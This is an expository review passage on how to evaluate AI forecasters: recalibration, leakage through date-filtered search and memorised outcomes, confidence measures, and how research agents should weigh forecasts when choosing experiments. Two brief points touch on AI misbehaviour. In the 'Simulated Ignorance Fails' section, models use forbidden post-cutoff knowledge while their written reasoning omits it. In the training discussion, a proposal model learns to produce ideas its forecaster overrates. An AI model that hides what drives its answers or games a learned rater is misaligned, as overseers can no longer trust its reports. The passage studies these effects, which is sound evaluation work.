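A hundred questions are also few for such fine distinctions. With the file, A put ten more forecasts on the right side of 50%. The documents may have corrected ten forecasts and spoiled none, which would almost never happen by chance. But they may instead have corrected 20 and spoiled 10, and random changes would produce an imbalance at least that large in about one test in ten. The tester therefore needs to see how each forecast changed, as well as the two totals.

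### Base rates, recalibration and repeated runs

Real models can be in A's position. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 75% did, so a constant forecast at that rate scores 0.185. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.223, so it fails the first check. It had answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials.

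Fezzi then applied Platt scaling, fitting the formula on one half of the trials and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. DeepSeek's score fell to 0.148. Calibration error had made up about a third of the original score, but the model's forecasts did distinguish between many of the trials. The same correction lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score only from 0.101 to 0.091.

The base-rate check can also mislead when a test mixes different kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall. The second looks better, although someone who needs warnings of rare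 disasters would want the first. Reporting scores separately for each kind of question avoids the problem.

Wrongly recorded outcomes in the question set can distort recalibration too. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in one automated method for resolving questions. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, perfectly calibrated 99% forecasts will seem to come true only about 96% of the time. A correction fitted to those outcomes would make good forecasts too cautious.

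Repeated runs show how much of a change in a forecast is random. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which tests how misleading news shifts forecasts, includes this control. The researchers ran a small Qwen model twice on the same questions with the same material. Each forecast was the median of five answers, yet the two runs differed by six percentage points on average, and 12% of the forecasts flipped between yes and no.

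If the differences follow a bell curve, noise of this size adds only about 0.003 to the Brier score of a single run. It matters more for individual cases, such as the five-point rise in the Opus agent's forecast after it read about COP30.

Averaging removes this variation but not the errors all the runs share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which 12 language models forecast 31 yes-or-no questions. Their combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, but the average forecast was significantly above 50%, which suggests a shared tendency toward yes. Recalibration could correct that tendency, but not an error caused by all 12 models misreading the same report.

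### When the evidence contains the outcome

The gain from evidence is meaningful only if the documents do not reveal the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the date filters that many backtests rely on. They searched Google for pages about 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to before each question opened. At least one page directly gave the answer for 41% of the questions, and for 55% when they used DuckDuckGo.

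They then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025.

| Pages shown | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages that gave the answer or a strong hint | 0.108 |

A tester who trusted the filter could have credited search with a large improvement, when the legitimate pages hardly helped. This doesn't show that search is useless in general, because El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions for having answers that Google had leaked. The model also received about 73 clean pages per question and may have missed the useful ones.

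Some leaks are hard to catch. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2016 article whose text leaked nothing, but its sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had happened.

Search engines also rank old pages using what people learned later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page were correctly dated, the selection would still contain a hint about later events.

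Filters reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, 1.37% stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks are independent, an agent that reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one leak, although many of the leaked facts may be irrelevant to the question.

Another difficulty is that the pages a backtest keeps can depend on what happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that Agentic Time Machine, a rival backtest, screens pages with a model that is given both the question and its outcome.

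The safest remedy is to save search results before anyone knows the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* for 150 prediction-market questions, querying four search services every two days. After the markets settled, they repeated the searches with date filters, and the results nearly stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

Leaks can also come from the question itself. Fezzi's prompts included the number of patients in each trial. For a trial that stopped early, the registry replaces the planned number with the number enrolled before it stopped, so an unusually small figure suggests that the trial did not finish. Ranking trials by actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment put a completed trial above a stopped one 75.5% of the time, which was better than a statistical model that used all the fields. Some of DeepSeek's apparent knowledge may have come from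 this clue.

Models tend to react to any new material, so even a clean document can move a forecast for the wrong reason. *The Corroboration Illusion* therefore includes a placebo of five balanced articles per question and subtracts the placebo's effect when estimating the effect of misleading news. A test of real evidence could use the same control.

Another useful sign is whether forecasts improve when news arrives. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays resolved markets as a fixed series of dates. Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models tested, and the gains were larger on dates when more new evidence had become available. Random variation or a general change in confidence would not produce that pattern.

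### Why scores before and after a cutoff mislead

Some testers try to measure knowledge without supplying any documents. They compare a model's scores on events from before its training cutoff, which it may know about, with its scores on later events. If knowledge matters, the model should score better on the earlier events.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found the opposite. Their Resolved Market Forecasting study gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and no other information. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

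| Model | Training cutoff | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

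Murphy's identity explains the odd result. The Opus forecasts had higher resolution on the earlier questions than on the later ones (0.048 against 0.034), as one would expect if the model knew more about them. But they also had a higher calibration error (0.023 against 0.012), and the outcomes were closer to an even split, so the outcome variance was higher (0.233 against 0.215). Relative to the base rate, Opus did slightly better on the events it could have known about, beating it by 0.026 on the earlier questions and by 0.022 on the later ones.

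The Qwen models' scores also suggest that the later questions were easier. They improved about as much as Claude's, even though none of those outcomes could have been in the Qwen models' training data.

The dividing line was also wrong for three of the four Claude models, because their cutoffs fall after June 2025. Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 later questions, and about 480 of them had resolved before its cutoff. Opus 4.1 was the only one of the four for which all the later questions were new.

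Comparing scores across a cutoff can also suggest memorisation where there is none. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least a month after the models' cutoffs. Relative to human forecasts, four of the models did better on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, by as much as 0.061. The usual check would have classed this as memorisation, although none of the four could have seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to the models' background knowledge, which is still fresh a month after the cutoff but out of date a year later.

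They also prove that no amount of such data can settle the question. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. It may have reached that score without remembering any outcomes, or remembered outcomes may have improved its score from 0.20 to 0.15. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help.

A faint memory of the outcome is enough to inflate a model's score. Suppose that without any such memory, a model would give 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a trace of memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error drops by three quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie confirmed that a little exposure matters by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news stories, except that one copy's stories stated the outcomes. One such story per question improved the Brier score by about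 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

Measuring the inflation requires information from outside the test. Researchers can look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because the benefit of recent knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop there. They can also compare the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods and found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, based on 60 questions before that date and 339 after it. They found no significant jump at the cutoffs of several other models, but in most of those tests they could have missed an effect smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

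The comparison model has to be well chosen. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055, although comparison with a better-matched model had shown no significant leakage.

### Telling a model to forget

If a model may remember the outcome, a tester can instruct it to use only what people knew on an earlier date. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these questions, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, and the other 276 resolved after every model's data ended. They told the models to use no knowledge from after 1 January 2023.

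The instruction closed 48% of the score gap between the two sets. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Widely reported events may be harder for a model to ignore.

This study handles question difficulty better than the Polymarket one because it has a human benchmark. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, so people found the two sets about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 on the first set and 0.24 on the second.

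Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which was before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may come from its more recent background knowledge, but a difference of 0.068 would be large for that alone.

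Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. Under the instruction, about 99% of the reasoning models' explanations did not mention later events, a slightly higher share than for the other models. Yet the reasoning models had the larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067. As with EF-8B, the written reasoning left out something that influenced the forecast.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check for this without knowing any outcomes by asking a model for an economic forecast twice. Both prompts forbid using knowledge from after May 2002 and give the same US interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). One prompt gives the date as May 2005, when those were the actual figures, and the other as February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution.

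The researchers tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth. None of the three passed.

Failing the test suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a model might just treat 2030 differently from 2005. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the knowledge limit close to the models' release dates and trying a range of future dates. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, which makes memory the more likely explanation. Passing is only weak evidence against leakage, because a model could use forbidden knowledge in both forecasts and reach the same answer.

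### Giving every forecaster the same evidence

Tao and colleagues gave four models the same saved search results in the same order. All four did worse than the market prices. Replacing one search service with another changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. The four services mostly returned different pages for the same question.

A tester who compares two complete systems can therefore mistake a better search engine for a better model. Even with fixed evidence, a different set of pages might favour a different model. Tao and colleagues also had a separate model write the searches, so their comparison doesn't measure how well each forecaster would have searched on its own.

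They then looked at the cases where a model trailed the market most. They attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the model had missed as to misreading, which supports the information view. But the market is a poor substitute for the better forecaster in A's example, who saw only A's file. Traders can read anything, so the gap reflects both missing information and differences in judgement, and separating the two requires deciding which facts mattered.

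Memory can spoil this check too, because a model that remembers an outcome can seem to read the documents better than it does. Fezzi found that the four models could name the exact registry number of 43–69% of the cancer trials from a description of the design alone. To see whether memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 in ranking trials, Fezzi compared trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen with trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. The lead was smallest in the first group (0.01) and largest in the second (0.24), the opposite of what memory would produce. The second group had only 43 trials, nine of them stopped, so the size of that lead is very uncertain.

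### What a low ECE can hide

Many studies judge a model's confidence by its ECE alone, which does not measure resolution. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) show how much this omission can matter. They tested small Qwen models on trivia and mathematics and measured confidence in three ways: what the model stated, what a probe estimated from its activations, and how often ten answers to the same question agreed.

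The three ECEs over all the test questions were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. The table covers the 842 questions for which the researchers had all three measures.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, 15 groups | ECE, 10 groups | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

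Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. After the researchers' correction, stated confidence stayed close to the base rate, which kept its ECE low without separating right answers from wrong ones. The number of groups also matters, since the probe looks clearly worse than stated confidence with 15 groups but nearly equal to it with ten.

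Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting which of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and has an ECE of zero. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. His ECE is about 0.01, because one in five of his favourites won rather than one in ten. Yet he has named five people worth watching, and his Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

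The way the tester asks for confidence also matters. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of the cases with such high numbers, the model passed when a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose two. Under those rules, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds.

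A model that seems to misjudge its confidence may therefore give more useful information when asked a different question. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate several things after each task, including their confidence and how much effort the task took. Effort ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, and they were less over-optimistic. Neither study used forecasts of world events, and the models in the first were small. But a tester who finds that stated confidence has low resolution should try measuring agreement between repeated answers before concluding that the model cannot tell its good forecasts from its bad.

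## What should an AI research agent trust?

A research agent is an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. It can propose far more experiments than its budget allows. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better recipes for building other language models. They estimated that this would require testing 25,600 proposals, each taking about 45 hours on one advanced chip. Running them all would have taken roughly 1.15 million chip-hours and cost over $16 million, so they had another language model forecast most of the results.

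Any agent with a limited budget makes forecasts like these, even if it never states a probability, because it runs the experiments it expects the most from and drops the rest. How far it should rely on its forecasts depends on what is wrong with them.

### Choosing among 100 experiments

Suppose forecasters A and B each choose from the same 100 experiments, which cost 1 each to run and 40 of which would succeed. As before, A gives 50 of the experiments a 90% chance of success, and 30 of those would succeed. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 10 of those would succeed. B gives every experiment a 40% chance.

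If an experiment costs 1 and a success pays 2, it is worth running when its chance of success is above 50%. A runs her 50 favourites, of which 30 succeed, and earns 30 × 2 − 50 = 10. B expects to lose money on every experiment, so runs none and earns nothing. A earns more even though her Brier score is slightly worse than B's (0.25 against 0.24).

If a success is worth only 1.5, an idea is worth running only if its chance of success is above 67%. A still runs her favourites because she believes they have a 90% chance, and she loses 5 (30 × 1.5 − 50). Recalibration would have lowered her 90% to 60%, and she would have run nothing.

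| Payoff of a success | Break-even chance | A, as stated | A, recalibrated | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 17% | 130 | 140 | 140 |

At a payoff of 6, A runs too few experiments. She skips those she gave a 10% chance, but 20% of them would succeed, and running all 50 would earn her another 10. At payoffs of 2 and 3, her overconfidence does not reduce her earnings, because the break-even chance does not fall between any probability she states and the true frequency.

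A's overconfidence also does no harm if she has to run a fixed number of experiments. If that number is 20, A picks from the ones she rates most likely to succeed and can expect 12 successes, while B picks at random and can expect 8. Recalibration would not change A's choice, because it leaves the order of her forecasts the same. An agent can therefore use poorly calibrated probabilities if it only needs to find the best few candidates, but it needs well-calibrated ones to decide whether any of them are worth the money.

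### What each fault leaves usable

| Diagnosis | What the agent can trust | What to do about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but informed | Its ranking | Correct the probabilities using past results |
| Calibrated but uninformed | Its average | Find more facts before choosing between candidates |
| Late but right | The direction it predicts | Correct the dates, or decide without them |
| Misjudges evidence | The documents it found | Have another forecaster read them |

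A is informed but overconfident, while B is calibrated but uninformed. B's 40% forecast is still useful to a laboratory deciding whether to fund all 100 experiments together. With about 40 expected successes and a payoff of 3, funding them all is a good investment. But B can't help the laboratory choose which 20 to run first.

An agent might correctly predict that a new training method will overtake the old one, but expect this to take 40 hours of training when it would take only 20. The agent can trust its choice of method, but if it also trusts its time estimate and has a 24-hour budget, it will reject an experiment that would have worked. Run times seem hard to predict. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict the output of machine-learning programs was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. It is less clear whether AI systems generally expect scientific advances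 too late, because CUSP included only advances that had already happened.

If an agent misjudges evidence, more searching may not help, because it could misread the new documents too. A developer can instead have a different model or a person assess the documents.

Some agents have several faults at once, and some have no signal they can trust. In SciPredict, the models' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so they could not have trusted their rankings either. A diagnosis that holds for one kind of experiment may fail for another, so a developer has to check it on the agent's own work.

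### Predicting machine-learning results

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. To vary the results, the researchers asked for half the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the program, its current score and the proposed change. The analysis covers 269 of the changes.

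The table gives each change in standard deviations, so a change of 1 is typical for that task. R² ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation that a straight line through the predictions and results explains.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Average prediction when the result is 1 | Average result when the prediction is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
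| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues report the fourth column and conclude that every model underestimates large changes, but even an ideal forecaster would appear to do this. If each change is the sum of two equally variable parts and nobody can foresee the second, the best possible forecast is the first part alone. When the total is 2, each part contributed 1 on average, so the forecast averages 1. It looks too small only because the comparison selects cases by their actual change.

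An agent has to start from its forecast, so it needs the last column, which is R² divided by the fourth column. All five models predicted changes that were too large. When Opus predicted an improvement of 1, for example, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. Enlarging the predictions to correct for underestimation would make them worse. Opus is overconfident but informed, so it should shrink its predictions by about a fifth and keep their order.

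The ranking is useful but far from perfect. Using a simple model with bell-curve distributions, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the change Opus ranks highest would improve on the average change by about 70% as much as the best change would. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36%. These estimates may be optimistic for real research, where every proposal is meant to help, because it may be easier for a model to recognise a harmful change than to rank a dozen plausible improvements.

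Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on a leaf classification task. These figures are rough, since each task had only about 34 changes, but an agent should not assume that success on one task will carry over to the next. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Opus from 0.35 to 0.49, but did little for the other two. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about those same ideas.

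Some forecast error is due to chance, which researchers can measure in machine-learning experiments by rerunning them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier experiments and scores in the same research project. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. They also ran 24 of the experiments nine times each, and estimated that a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would still have an error of 0.211.

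The best models had closed about half the gap between those two figures. Better forecasting could reduce their errors further, but not below 0.211. The true limit is probably higher, because the repeated runs did not include differences in how a programmer might carry out the same plan.

### Records of past experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested models without a history of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how much such a history would help. They collected 2,653 records, each describing a setting, a change and its measured effect. The records covered nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, improving their mathematics, and making them run faster, and took about 172,000 chip-hours to produce. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the effects of changes that were not in the records it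 saw.

The researchers compared forecasts made without records, those made with records from the same setting, and those made with 244 records from four other settings. They also had the model pick three experiments out of 16 and measured how much gain it lost by missing the best one. They then simulated research projects with eight rounds of three experiments each.

| Records from | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records | Reduction in lost gain | Increase in best result after eight rounds |
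|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting | 0.51 | 0.77 | 58% | 15.8% |
| Other settings | 0.63 | 0.73 | 52% | 11.6% |

The first column of correlations differs between the rows because each row averages over a different group of five settings. The last column comes from five simulated projects in one setting, so it is less certain.

Records helped more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89. Among the 13 models tested in that setting, the worst one with records beat the best one without them. This strongly supports the information view for this kind of task, since the models could use the facts once they had them.

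Records from other settings improved the ranking of candidates more than they improved the predicted values. They lowered the average error by only about 7%, and in one of the five settings the error rose even though the ranking improved. An agent with such records should therefore use them to choose between candidates but be cautious about the size of the gain it expects.

Borrowed records can also lead to wrong predictions. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and in most of the records, similar changes involving it had improved results. A simple formula that averaged the results of the most similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the Nanochat model by 0.018 on the researchers' scale. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus had no records, but it took the existing recipe into account and so predicted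 a decline of 0.035. The records were correct but no longer applied, like the outdated memories that make models overconfident.

### Forecasting one's own experiments

*rTaste* tested how well AI models can predict the results of experiments they design themselves, using six models and seven recent papers about language technology. Working alone or in teams, the models proposed 415 small experiments. For each one, they set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least five percentage points, and gave the probability that the result would pass it. A separate agent then attempted all 415, including those the models had ranked last.

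The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base-rate forecast. But their background reading had no measurable benefit. They scored only 0.006 better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw just the paper and the plans, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts that all six models made from the plans gave 0.179, so an agent may gain more from asking other models than from reading more itself.

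On average, four of the models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low. A developer who assumed that all agents are overconfident and lowered their probabilities would have made the two Claude models' forecasts worse.

GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller models, was poor at forecasting whether its own experiments would pass. Its forecasts scored 0.251, where lower is better, and it would have scored about 0.206 by always giving its experiments' overall pass rate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.170 after reading only Luna's plans, so the plans were worth trusting even though Luna's forecasts were not.

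The agents' rankings of experiments were less useful than their forecasts. Three models, two of which were also among the six being tested, judged the finished experiments. The agent's first choice was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious follow-up first and then rank it first, so the ranking may have added little to the original order.

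*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tests whether making predictions improves an agent's research. The agent, running on GLM-4.7, wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each version of a program, it had to predict a range for the program's score, and afterwards compare the result with the prediction. Smith removed parts of this procedure one at a time and ran each version of the agent ten times.

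In the five versions that kept the prediction step, the result fell inside the predicted range 32–61% of the time. The agent was not told what share of results its ranges should contain, so these percentages alone do not show how badly calibrated it was. But in four of the five versions, most results outside the range fell below it, which means the agent expected too much from its own programs. Its predictions did not improve during a run, even though it could see how earlier ones had turned out.

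Removing the prediction step did not lower the average score after 15 rounds, which was 0.843 without the step and 0.794 with the full procedure. Smith calculates that with ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, so this does not show that predicting was harmful. The version without predictions also skipped a step in which the agent listed possible obstacles. The version that never compared its predictions with the results had the least accurate ranges, at 32%, but its programs had a higher average score than the full procedure's, at 0.854. More accurate predictions did not accompany better research in this experiment, which covered only one model and one task.

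Jaffe and Sherburn found weak evidence of the opposite. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and rules for stopping a failing run. The computing time it needed to reach the same result fell by a factor of about 1.4, but the 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, which could explain any gain.

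### Explanations and decisions

Agents usually explain why they expect an experiment to work, and a good explanation ought to improve the forecast. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 336 planned changes to machine-learning systems. A model forecast the effect of each change from a plain description alone, then with an agent's explanation added, and then with an explanation written for a different case.

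When the model in the study predicted whether chemicals are toxic, explanations made its forecasts more consistent but hardly changed their average error. The difference between two forecasts of the same case shrank by 65% with the right explanation and by 59% with the explanation for another case. The average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the other one.

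The comparison with the other explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both cases made the same change to the same task, with only a different random selection of data. But the right explanation also did no better than the plain description. Agreement between repeated forecasts can be a good sign of confidence on trivia and mathematics, but here an explanation made the forecasts agree without making them more accurate. An agent should therefore be wary of agreement between forecasts that all rely on the same explanation.

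The model also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. On a second group of tasks, which used ordinary tables of data, the ranges contained only about half. Giving the model explanations made the ranges 21% wider, but they didn't contain more of the results. However, more than half of these explanations reached the model as empty forms because an earlier step had failed to extract their contents. Giving the full text to a related model still did not clearly improve accuracy.

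The forecaster could make use of an explanation that contained new information. In a separate test with 40 tasks, the researchers wrote a note revealing the hidden mathematical form of the data, which largely determined whether the planned change would help. The average error was 6.4 percentage points without the note, 3.8 with it and 8.2 with a false one. The agents' own explanations probably added little to what the description already implied. An agent would do better to look for a fact that would change the forecast, since explaining what it already believes more fully is unlikely to help.

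*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between evidence and conclusions in larger decisions. AI systems were given 500 tasks, such as naming the main obstacle in a research area or ranking plans for the coming months. The systems could use only papers from before a cutoff, and the researchers compared the systems' answers with what later papers pursued.

Systems that searched the papers and reasoned in several steps gave more persuasive answers, but their decisions were only slightly better. With GPT-5.2, persuasiveness rose from 0.69 to about 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on human ratings. Agreement with later research rose from 0.62 to 0.64–0.65. In one case, a system supported its answer well with earlier papers but ranked a research direction last because the tools for it were immature. In the reference answer, the lack of mature tools was the most urgent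 problem to solve.

Tian and colleagues describe four errors the systems made in going from evidence to a decision. The systems chose a topic that was too broad or too narrow, confused a cause with a symptom, recommended the wrong kind of action, or aimed at the wrong time horizon. The researchers then added a check before the final answer. In tasks about obstacles, for example, the system had to separate the failures it had read about from their underlying causes. Across all the tasks, these checks raised the score for factual accuracy by 0.051 and for agreement with later research by 0.028.

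The gains are modest, but they came without any new documents, so they are evidence of judgement loss. The standard of comparison is what researchers went on to pursue, which was not necessarily the best choice, so an agent that does well on ForeSci may be good at predicting research fashions.

### Should forecasts decide what runs?

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for letting forecasts decide. The researchers gave their agent 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At every step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose which one to run by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The researchers asked only for comparisons because they had found that models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

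On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, picking at random scored 0.684 and picking by forecast scored 0.711. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have scored 0.748, ignoring the extra compute. Forecasts alone achieved about 40% of that possible gain. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, or about 70% of the gain. With or without pilots, picking by forecast took only about 15 hours to match the score that random picking reached in 24.

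The first argument against trusting forecasts is that an agent that picks the experiments with the highest forecasts will tend to pick ones whose forecasts are too high. Suppose 16 experiments would all bring no gain, and the forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 forecasts will average about 1.8. If the agent runs that experiment, it will gain nothing, even though the forecasts as a group were unbiased. This may partly explain why most results in Smith's study fell below the predicted range, since the agent wrote the programs it expected to do best.

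Training makes the problem worse. Lin and colleagues rewarded their model for proposals that the forecaster rated highly, so it learned to produce ones that the forecaster overrated. When the forecaster's records stayed fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers corrected this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records. On one group of tasks, the average gain from the trained model's proposals was then more than twice the gain from GPT-6 Sol's. Even so, 39% of them made the target model worse, so someone still had to run them to find out which ones worked.

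The agent may also never learn how the experiments it rejects would have turned out. At a payoff of 2, A runs none of the experiments she gave a 10% chance of success, so she never finds out that 20% of them would succeed. If the payoff later rises to 6, she will wrongly skip them all. Running a few at random would give her only a little evidence. She would need to run about 50 to notice the error, because she would then expect ten successes, and ten or more would occur only about one time in forty if 10% were correct.

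Forecasts of success can also favour the wrong experiments. In *rTaste*, the agent's first choice passed its threshold in 47% of cases and its last choice in 29%, so agents tended to prefer tests that were likely to pass. But half of the sound experiments that missed the threshold were still informative, mostly because they counted against the hypothesis. To choose informative experiments, an agent should estimate how much a result would change its plans, as well as how likely the result is to be positive.

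Together, these results favour using forecasts to decide the order of experiments, as long as the agent keeps checking the forecasts. It should use part of its budget to test its highest-rated candidates, where overestimates do the most damage, and part to test candidates it would otherwise reject. Bansal and colleagues similarly conclude that predictions can help set priorities but cannot yet replace the experiments.

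### When to run the experiment instead

An agent that is unsure about an experiment can look for more facts or try the experiment on a small scale. Suppose again that a success pays 2. The documents that improved A's forecasts would raise the number of successes among her 50 favourites from 30 to 35, and her earnings from 10 to 20.

Now suppose that she has no documents, but that a pilot costing 0.1 reveals whether an experiment will succeed. Piloting all 100 costs 10, and running the 40 that will succeed earns 40, so she ends up with 30 without needing a forecast. If each pilot costs 0.3, her best piloting plan is to test only her favourites, which earns 15, less than she would earn with the documents. Real pilots are less reliable, so they have to cost even less to be worth running.

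Cheap experiments are already common. In *rTaste*, a single agent could propose five experiments and have them run for about $15 in total. At that price, careful forecasting is hardly worth the effort. But the training runs that Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid cost hundreds of dollars each, so a forecast that rules out even a few bad candidates saves more than it costs.

An experiment that loses on average can also be worth running if its result guides later choices. At a payoff of 1.5, an experiment with a 60% chance of success loses 0.1 on average. But suppose its success would show that a second experiment is certain to work too. The second would earn 0.5, and the agent has a 60% chance of getting to run it, which adds 0.3 to the first experiment's value and brings it to 0.2. A better forecast of the first result might not provide the same opportunity, because the agent would still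 be uncertain about the second. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such benefits are large, since records of old experiments improved choices even in other settings.

More information has no value when it cannot change the decision. If an experiment has a 5% chance of success and needs 50% to break even, the agent can drop it without refining the estimate. The effort is better spent on candidates near the break-even point.

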